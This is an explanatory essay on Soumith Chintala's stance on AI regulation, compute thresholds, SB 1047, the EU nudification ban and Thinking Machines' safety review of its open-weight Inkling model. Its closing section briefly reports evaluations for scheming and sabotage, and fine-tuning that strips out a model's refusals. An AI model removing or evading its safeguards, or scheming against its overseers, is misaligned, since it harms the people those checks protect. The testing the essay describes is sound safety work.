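# Soumith Chintala on regulating AI applications rather than model development

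## Who Soumith Chintala is and what Chintala has said about AI rules

Soumith Chintala is an engineer and AI researcher who co-created PyTorch, the free software library that most AI researchers use to build and train their models. Since January 2026 he has been chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. His name comes up in the debate over what AI law should regulate. Some people want legal duties on the companies that train powerful models, before anyone can misuse them. Others would regulate what people do with AI and leave engineers free to train and publish models, partly because they suspect that the largest companies would welcome safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Chintala sympathizes with the second group, but his remarks on law are few and mostly short, so their exact wording and dates matter.

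Chintala grew up in India and first tried to become a visual-effects artist. He said in a March 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust*, that he turned out to be very bad at it. He got his start in AI at New York University with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2014. At FAIR, the company's research lab, he worked on early methods for generating images and then on PyTorch, a library of about a thousand basic mathematical operations. Researchers combine these operations to build models, and PyTorch handles the tedious work of running each one quickly on the available chips.

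In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) wrote that he had spent eleven years at Meta and almost eight leading PyTorch, with a break for robotics between 2020 and 2022. He put PyTorch's adoption in AI above 90% and wrote that virtually every major AI company runs it in production. These claims come from a founder of PyTorch, but nobody seriously disputes that it is the standard library. He also helped with the computing infrastructure for Llama 2, one of the language models Meta released for free.

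This background qualifies Chintala to describe how people build models, but gives him no special authority on law. His employer, Meta, also had a stake in the matter. In the podcast, he explained that Meta opened its AI research because slow progress in AI was holding back its products, and that the company did not much care who owned the advances. In his farewell essay, he thanks Mark Zuckerberg for seeing open source as "a sound business strategy". Chintala says he would push open source whatever he was paid for, which is easy to believe given his record. Still, his convictions matched Meta's interests for the eleven years he worked there.

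He announced his departure on 6 November 2025, describing his next step only as "Something small. Something new." He joined Thinking Machines Lab the same month, according to TelecomLive's *Meet the new Indian-origin CTO of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines*. The company's co-founder Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, named him chief technology officer on 14 January 2026, in a post that New India Abroad (2026) reprinted. He replaced Barret Zoph. The speaker listing for AI Engineer, a conference series, gives the same role and a continuing affiliation with New York University. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company raised $2 billion in its first funding round, before it had released anything.

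### From training to use

That first model, Inkling, makes it easy to see where a law can apply, because it has gone through every stage in public.

The first stage was training, which adjusts the numbers that make up a model, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *Inkling* that the Inkling model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and that the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text, image, audio and video). A common rule of thumb for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is six operations per active parameter per token. That gives a rough estimate of 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). At this stage nobody outside the company has used the model, and nobody can know what people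 will do with it.

Thinking Machines Lab then released the weights in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell them. Weights published this way are called open weights. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, distinguishes release from deployment in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). Release means giving the weights and code to a third party, and deployment means running the model, whether inside the company or for customers. People often confuse the two. When Howard wrote in June 2024, OpenAI had released few if any significant language models for years, but it was deploying them worldwide through ChatGPT.

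Deployment can happen in layers. Thinking Machines Lab runs Inkling on its own platform, Tinker, where customers adapt the model to their needs. Other firms can run it too. Hugging Face offers one-click hosting of a smaller version (*Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, 2026). A software company might then build a product, such as a tutoring service, on a hosted copy without handling the weights itself.

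The last stage is use, such as when a pupil asks the tutoring service about fractions, or a swindler has the same model write a thousand convincing fake letters from a bank.

A rule on models is a legal duty triggered by training or releasing a model, however people later use it. In Inkling's case, it would fall on Thinking Machines Lab. A rule on uses is a duty or ban that depends on what an AI product does or what someone does with it. It would fall on the tutoring company if its product harmed children, and on the swindler. Howard's distinction matters here because a company can earn billions from a model it deploys but never releases, so a duty triggered only by release would exempt that company but bind developers of open weights.

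### What Chintala has said, in order

Chintala's first known comment on AI rules is an October 2023 post about the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that month. The order tied reporting duties to the amount of compute used in training. The post is his only known comment on a specific rule about models. In another 2023 post, he complained that a single company's closed effort "rate limits against people's imaginations and needs". The hosts of Latent Space read that line to him in March 2024.

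Their interview is the fullest account of his views. Chintala, then still at Meta, called himself "irrationally interested in open source." He said openness would lead to better outcomes for society, while closed AI would concentrate power in a way he found hard to trust. He spoke at length about who gets to use models, who gets to improve them and why companies give them away, but he did not say that governments should regulate applications.

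Chintala discussed the law more directly in June 2024, in an on-stage conversation in New York with a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed. Lightspeed's *Highlights from #GenNYC* (2024), published on 18 June, includes his reaction to the dispute over a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. He said "I think we need moments like these", because they show where AI conflicts with rights people already have. The heading above this quotation calls legal disputes over generative AI a good thing, but that phrase is Lightspeed's, and the firm edited the quotations for clarity. Chintala endorsed a public argument about which rights to preserve, which falls short of endorsing a statute. He was also more guarded about open models than in March. He said they would probably never be as smooth as a product built by one company from end to end, though they were "way more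 democratized".

A month later he gave an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, held in Vienna from 21 to 27 July (AIhub, *What's on the programme at #ICML2024?*, 2024). In the abstract, *Unapologetically Open Science* (2024), Chintala called the field's turn towards closed, proprietary work "alarming for scientific progress". The causes he listed included energy, resources, capital pressure, geopolitics and the breakdown of older norms around intellectual property, but not safety regulation. If he had thought safety rules were a main force closing off AI, he would probably have named them, although the abstract is short and the talk may have gone further.

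Since then he has said little about law. His farewell essay of November 2025 is about colleagues and access ("Keep making AI delicious and accessible"). In a July 2026 product announcement on X, he introduced Inkling as the company's "first general model" and stressed its open weights, according to Latent Space's newsletter.

Chintala has said that open AI is better for society than closed AI, that closed AI concentrates power, and that disputes over people's existing rights are useful. It is reasonable to infer from those remarks that he prefers rules on uses to rules on models, but no dated quotation has surfaced in which he says that the law should govern applications. Attributing to him the idea that established companies gain from safety rules is likewise an inference, with no dated quotation to support it. In March 2024 he worried aloud about power gathering in "just two or three providers",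 but he did not blame regulation for it.

The explicit argument for regulating AI applications rather than model development comes from others. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI teacher and entrepreneur, asked for "good regulations to govern AI applications" and opposed regulating the underlying technology in *Keep Open Source Free*, a November 2023 column. Howard made the same case in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, adding that liability for model makers would leave only big businesses able to build general-purpose tools. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported LeCun's warning that rules on research and development could end in "regulatory capture", where established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. All three say what lawmakers should or should not regulate, whereas Chintala mostly talks about who gets access.

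His employers' positions do not establish his own view either. Meta was among more than 200 signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Chintala had left Meta eight months earlier. Thinking Machines Lab is not on the list of signatories published with the letter, although it had released its own open model, Inkling, nine days before. Its absence may have a mundane explanation. Axios points out, though, that Inkling's openness does not commit the company to opening later models, and that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

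### The student in India

Chintala has repeatedly argued for access, drawing on his own life. For part of his youth he had no internet, and at college he had only a slow mobile-phone connection. He told Latent Space that knowledge was "very centralized", and that as it spread online he could learn faster without paying anything. He thinks this is a large part of why he ended up where he did.

He then asks what today's AI offers a student in India with no money. A closed model costs money beyond a certain amount of use, which rules it out for this student. But the student can download an open model and make something with it, he said, even if they don't understand the licence.

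He then turned to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Developers use human feedback to train models towards the answers people prefer, so the people who give the feedback shape the model. Chintala, who was living in New York, described Silicon Valley as a bubble where friends chat about Dyson spheres (imagined structures that would enclose a star to collect its energy), and he doubted that decisions made there would suit everyone else. He concluded that "if you want human aligned stuff, you want all humans to give feedback", and that all humans need access to the technology first. At the Lightspeed event, he said that a provider in California may build in biases that do not work for much of the world, and that an open model lets other people adapt the system to their own market without waiting for the provider.

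Chintala himself pointed out a weakness in this argument, which is that giving people access to a model does not by itself produce feedback. OpenAI sees how people respond to ChatGPT and can train on those responses. People who run open models use dozens of separate programs, and Chintala said in March 2024 that most of them had no button for rating an answer. He guessed that the feedback reaching open developers amounted to less than 1% of usage, and he wanted someone to build a common place to collect it. By his account, open models were reaching many people who had almost no say in how the next ones turned out. A company with a closed model, a free service and users in every country could, in principle, gather a wider range of opinions.

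Size is another difficulty, and it has grown since Chintala spoke. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, Inkling's weights take up about 490 gigabytes. That is too much for a student's laptop, so the student has to rent server time, much as with a closed model. Openness still helps because many hosts can offer the same weights and compete on price, and the smaller version needs less than a third of the space. But Chintala's 2024 description of open source as "available with no friction" fits PyTorch better than a model this big.

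Even so, the access argument is the best reason to read Chintala as favouring rules on uses. If a legal duty leads a developer to keep its weights private, the student loses access to the model without having done anything wrong. Under a rule on uses, the student can still download the model and has obligations only once there is a product that could hurt someone. However, this argument works only against rules that stop or discourage release. A duty to tell the government about a large training run might not affect the student at all if the developer remains free to publish the weights afterwards.

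## The compute threshold in the 2023 US executive order

Most of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told federal agencies what to study and write. But Section 4.2 put duties on companies when they trained a large enough model, which makes it a mild form of model regulation.

### What companies had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to (Federal Register, 2023). It defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do such things, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model.

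It is hard to know before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order set interim thresholds for use until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center had to report those too. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of the theoretical speed, according to *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. A real run would therefore take three to six weeks.

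A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how the company protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the company only had to share results from tests it had already run.

Under the order, a company could train a model of any size without a licence and then publish the weights. On open weights, the order only required Commerce to consult the public and send the president a report within 270 days. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of such rules from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) write at one point that the order required companies to red-team their models and secure the weights, but the order only required them to report on those things.

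People disagreed about how much the order would burden developers. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies likely to cross the threshold. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he expected any developer above it to "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, found little concrete action in the order, "only the foundation for potential future action".

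President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to AI. His administration still cited Order 14179 as the basis of its policy in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order issued in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so the reporting duty ended before any model known to exceed the threshold was released, although xAI probably owed a report while Grok-3 was still in training.

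### Chintala's arithmetic

In his October 2023 post, Chintala put the threshold about two orders of magnitude above the compute used to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Those are the dimensions of the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released that July. He added that the rule would cover GPT-4 if the rumours about its size were true. The known text comes from an aggregator and may be only part of a thread. In it, he mostly describes which models the rule would cover, and he does not call the threshold too low or object to thresholds in general.

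It is easy to repeat the calculation. For each token, a model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost. This is where the six in the rule of thumb comes from:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the 70-billion-parameter model, estimated training compute is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is 119 times higher, so Chintala is right that the difference is about two orders of magnitude. However, his figure for the model's training compute, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is six times too high and would put the threshold only 20 times above it. He may have applied the factor of six twice, which gives 5.04 × 10²⁴. The error does not affect his conclusion.

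His remark about GPT-4 is harder to defend. OpenAI has never published the model's size. In June 2023, Chintala had passed on a rumour that it had eight "experts" of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all, in a post that The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes. An expert is a section of the model that handles only some of the tokens. In July, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) gave a more detailed account behind a paywall, which soon leaked. According to the leaked version, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. It used only two experts for any one token, plus about 55 billion parameters that all tokens shared.

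The order counted operations, and a parameter that isn't used for a token adds none. Epoch AI therefore recommends in its guide counting only the active experts, which leaves about 277 billion parameters per token. Multiplying that by the number of tokens and by six gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters instead gives 1.4 × 10²⁶, just above it. The distinction between total and active parameters also matters for Inkling.

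| Model | Parameters counted | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest version | 70 billion (all) | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 119 times below |
| GPT-4, as rumoured | 1.8 trillion (all) | 13 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times above |
| GPT-4, as rumoured | 277 billion (active) | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 times below |
| Inkling | 975 billion (all) | 45 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 times above |
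| Inkling | 41 billion (active) | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 times below |

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives nearly the same figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, estimated from the hardware and the length of the training run. The hardware details are also second-hand, so this agreement is only limited confirmation. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, meaning the true value may be about 31 times higher or lower, a range that includes 10²⁶. Still, with 13 trillion tokens, GPT-4 would have had to use about 1.3 trillion parameters on every token to reach the threshold, and nothing in the detailed rumour suggests that. The figure of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ was already circulating when the order came out, and Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* used it. Chintala was probably wrong on this point, most likely because he counted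 every parameter.

### Whether training compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, wrote at length against compute thresholds in 2024, though Chintala himself did not argue about whether compute is a sensible trigger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports her view that nobody can say with confidence how compute relates to risk, that the link is shifting quickly, and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

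Good evidence supports the first of these claims. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, noted that Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, beat the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall. Epoch AI lists an earlier Llama 3 model of that size at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of its estimate for GPT-4. Part of the gain came from distillation and similar methods, in which developers train a small model to match a bigger one. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

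Developers can also make a model more capable after the expensive part of its training. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Soon after Biden signed the order, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani pointed out in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that anyone could cheaply fine-tune an openly released model to behave very differently, without having to register the result. They doubted that any criterion set in advance could predict how risky a particular model would be, but thought the reports, taken together, could give the government a better picture of the risks.

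The newest difficulty is compute used at deployment. A model can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below the threshold match one above it. The gain has limits, since an older model may not use vastly more compute well. But counting this compute toward the threshold would create a new problem, because the total would depend on how someone runs the model. The same weights could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another, which would make the threshold close to a rule on uses.

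Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They defend a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and say it should not by itself determine what safety measures a company must take. Tests of what a model can do are better evidence of risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists, or count its users until there is a product. A developer can calculate training compute from two planned numbers before training starts.

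They also say that outsiders can verify the figure, but this is much less true of outsiders other than the cloud companies that rent out the chips. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and in mid-2025 it could not confidently place 22 models below 10²⁵ FLOP. A government would therefore have to rely on reports from developers or their cloud providers.

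Another argument for the filter is that large runs are expensive. The leak put GPT-4's training cost at about $63 million. At that price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ would have cost around $300 million in 2023, which few small firms could afford. But the price keeps falling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports the approach, acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will erode many such measures over time. Lee (2025) illustrates the pace in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*. By Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's training compute, that capacity equals at least four runs of 10²⁶ operations a month in a single building.

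Regulators can change the threshold, and the order told the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it, since the same compute then produces a more capable model. If more small developers cross the threshold, that is a reason to raise it, and so is evidence that models of that size are harmless. A regulator could easily face all of these at once, which makes it less obvious which way to move the threshold.

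Heim and Koessler have the better argument when the threshold triggers only a duty to report. A false alarm then means some paperwork for a company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law that delays or blocks release based on compute alone, or against a government that assumes every model below the threshold is safe.

### Thresholds after the order

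The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Its total includes later fine-tuning and other changes the developer makes, though, as the California Department of Technology explains. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had advised against including these, partly because fine-tuning was usually a small share of the total. All developers above the threshold must publish certain information about new models and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The department must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider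 whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

New York's RAISE Act set a more complicated threshold. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million, which addressed one of the loopholes above. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how severe the incident is.

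The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵, and no revenue test. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from these. By the estimate in the table, Inkling is just above the European threshold, so Chintala's company may have released an open model that European law presumes to pose systemic risk but that the Biden order would not have covered.

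Critics in 2023 predicted that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models, and it has. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model exceeded 10²⁶. By mid-2025 Epoch AI listed Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. It also listed 33 models above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵. In May 2025 it projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The number in late 2026 is uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵.

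In an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published as *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order* (2023), Lebron predicted that the threshold would encourage OpenAI's competitors to build models up to the limit. He also expected it to revive research into getting more capable models from less training. Models did become much more efficient, but the order probably had little to do with it. Erdil thinks efficiency improved because companies wanted models that were cheaper to run for millions of users and had learned to train smaller models on more data.

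Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani had also suggested that the reporting scheme might lead to licensing. The two state laws that adopted the 10²⁶ figure require publication and reporting, but neither requires developers to get a licence before training. The federal government has since turned to a different trigger in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

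## Rules on harmful uses, and what they miss once a model is public

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new voice assistant for ChatGPT. One of its voices, Sky, sounded so much like Scarlett Johansson that her lawyers wrote to ask how the company had made it. OpenAI removed Sky, and the next month Chintala commented on the dispute at the Lightspeed event in New York.

He said that people have property rights, copyrights and rights over their likeness, and that AI models call some of these into question. He said disputes like this one would help people "organize with each other" and decide what to do about those rights. He spoke of "preserving or not preserving these rights", so in his view society might give some of them up.

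Johansson's complaint suits supporters of rules on uses because it would have been the same if OpenAI had used a tiny model, or no AI at all. In 1988 a US appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which a hired singer imitated her voice. Such a case concerns the imitation and doesn't stop the company from training models. Chintala also mentioned copyright, but many copyright disputes concern the copying of books and pictures for training, so a developer may owe an author something before anyone has used the model. Chintala did not distinguish between the two. His remarks fit a preference for rules on uses, but someone without that preference could have made them too.

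Michael Mignano, the Lightspeed partner who interviewed him, added that the courts could take a decade to settle these questions. Sky disappeared much sooner because it ran on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could switch it off for everyone at once.

### The European ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

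The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. It sets different rules for providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one. A provider may not offer a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not offer a general image tool if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer violates the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images, whatever the provider intended.

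Although this is a rule on uses, it affects how developers build models. They remain free to develop the technical capability, but the regulation's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which happen before release. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* exempts many open-source systems from other parts of the Act but not from its bans. A small team that wants to publish an image generator in Europe therefore has to address nudification before release. The burden is modest, but it shows that a rule on uses can also discourage an open release.

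The ban does much less to limit what people do in private. Suppose a man downloads an open image model, trains it further to remove its safeguards, and makes fake nudes of a colleague on his own computer. The original developer is probably not responsible, because the second part of the ban covers only what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation does not define "significant", so this is open to dispute when a safeguard is easy to remove. Anyone who publishes the altered model would probably count as a provider, even if they charge nothing.

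The man may be exempt, since the AI Act puts no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, written in early 2025, would narrow this exemption, because the Commission considers no crime purely personal, even if the criminal makes no money from it. The guidelines are non-binding, and under them his exemption would depend on whether his country punishes people for making such an image or only for sharing it. He may have broken other laws as well. But someone has to find out what he did first, and no company keeps a record of what he typed or could close his account.

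Apps and websites are easier to find. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. This is a sensible approach because users often reach these apps mainly through app stores.

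NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban began, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but a week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

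Members of the Parliament are among the victims. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or portrait.

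Shultz and colleagues found that these sites are small and often outside the EU, and that offenders are hard to identify. They want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they do business with. These checks could make it much harder to run a commercial site, which needs a web address and a way to take money, but the man with the altered model needs neither. In the same brief, they ask the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, which is much harder to enforce.

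### California's SB 1047

California came close to adopting a much stronger rule on models in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large and expensive models to adopt safeguards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), which summarized an early version, said the safeguards were "to prevent critical harms". These harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The final version would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, test the model before release, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm.

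These duties extended to copies of the model that other people had altered, unless those people had done a very large amount of further training. This was the most worrying part of the bill for a developer of open weights, because the company would have had to consider what strangers might turn its model into once it no longer controlled the copies.

Anjney Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a piece for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would make developers legally liable for the "downstream use or modification of their models". The bill was narrower than that suggests. It would not have made a developer liable for a swindler's letters or a fake nude, since neither is a critical harm. Jeremy Howard (2024) objected on behalf of open developers in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a personal submission to the bill's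 authors. Yoshua Bengio (2024), a pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, calling it a "light touch and measured first step".

No statement by Chintala on SB 1047 has surfaced. His name is not among the 228 listed on *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, although his former mentor Yann LeCun and several Meta employees did sign. This is weak evidence of his opinion, because most people in the field did not sign either. Surya Ganguli of Stanford University wrote "Regulate use cases" in the comments below the letter, which is the clearest statement there of the case for rules on uses.

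Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. This is close to the argument for regulating uses. But he also agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that small, specialized models could be just as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out developers by the size of their models but imposes lighter duties.

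Newsom's objection works well for ordinary harms, because a model that summarizes emails and one that helps decide who gets a loan should not face the same rules just because they are equally large. It works less well for the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not deploy the model in a setting a regulator has marked as high-risk.

### Releases that nobody can undo

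If someone misuses ChatGPT, OpenAI can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model. A company that has published its model's weights can delete the files and put up a safer version, but the old copies stay on other people's computers. The company also cannot take back its permission to use them. Inkling, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), and the copyright grant in that standard open-source licence is irrevocable.

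This is the main reason to doubt that rules on uses are enough. Critics also point out that a general model has too many uses for the law to police one by one, and that some harms are too large to leave to punishment afterwards.

The number of uses is the weakest of these points. Fraud is a crime with or without a language model, so lawmakers do not need a new rule for every misuse. The size of the harm is a much better argument. The threat of punishment deters companies with money to lose and people who expect to be caught. It may not deter someone willing to die in an attack, and no court could make that person compensate thousands of victims.

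Both problems are worse because a public release can't be undone. If researchers discover a year after release that a model is good at attacking power grids, the authorities can try to catch the attackers, but they can no longer keep the model from them. The size of a model like Inkling offers some protection, because users usually have to rent servers to run it, and the company that rents them out can refuse a customer. That protection weakens as models small enough to run without rented servers improve.

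Supporters of open release reply that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general model. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group with no stake in selling AI, made a similar point in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written while the EU was still debating the nudification ban. It argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, so holding a provider or deployer liable for "every conceivable use" of its product would cause serious problems. For a company that publishes weights, such liability would be close to a ban. The company could not monitor its users, correct their copies or buy insurance at a sensible price, so its lawyers would advise it to keep the weights private.

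The reply is convincing against unlimited liability, but lawmakers can impose narrower liability. The EU's ban is limited to foreseeable results and reasonable safeguards, and it takes into account that a provider can do less about misuse after an open-source release. SB 1047 covered only a short list of disasters. A developer can test whether a model can help someone make nerve gas without imagining every other use. It is harder to know how much such a test proves, because other people may later find ways to get more capability out of the same weights.

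The nudification ban does not cover biological weapons, and SB 1047 would not have helped the women in the European Parliament, because making fake nudes does not take a giant model and does not count as a critical harm under the bill.

### How Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling

In 2026, Chintala's company, Thinking Machines, had to decide whether a model was safe to publish. It explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) on 31 July, 16 days after releasing Inkling. The company was more guarded than the signatories of Microsoft's open letter had been a week earlier. It praised open models for putting AI development in many hands, but also wrote that "release is irreversible" and that releasing weights indiscriminately was not a safe path.

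Thinking Machines' main example is hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks without human guidance. If such a model's weights were public, defenders could use it to repair their software, but attackers could use it against any system not yet repaired. Thinking Machines doesn't claim to know which side would gain more.

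It proposes examining both the model and the world around it before a release. For the model, the company wants to know which harmful tasks it can do, how easily people can use those abilities, and what happens when someone removes the safeguards. The last question matters most for open weights, because refusals offer little protection if users can train them away.

Inkling went through three sets of tests. The company's own tests covered weapons, hacking and other misuse, and mixed harmful requests with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The company also gave four outside organizations early access. FAR.AI tested whether the model could help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Finally,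 the company fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The safety tests that NVIDIA lists with the model also include tests of versions with the refusals suppressed.

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk "beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". This is a reasonable test for one model, since withholding it would achieve little if attackers could download something equally good elsewhere. But it works poorly for a whole industry, because each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of companies could all pass while the total risk kept growing, without anyone having decided that the total was acceptable. Thinking Machines partly recognizes this problem, writing that staying behind the most dangerous models is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle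 images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make existing dangers more accessible.

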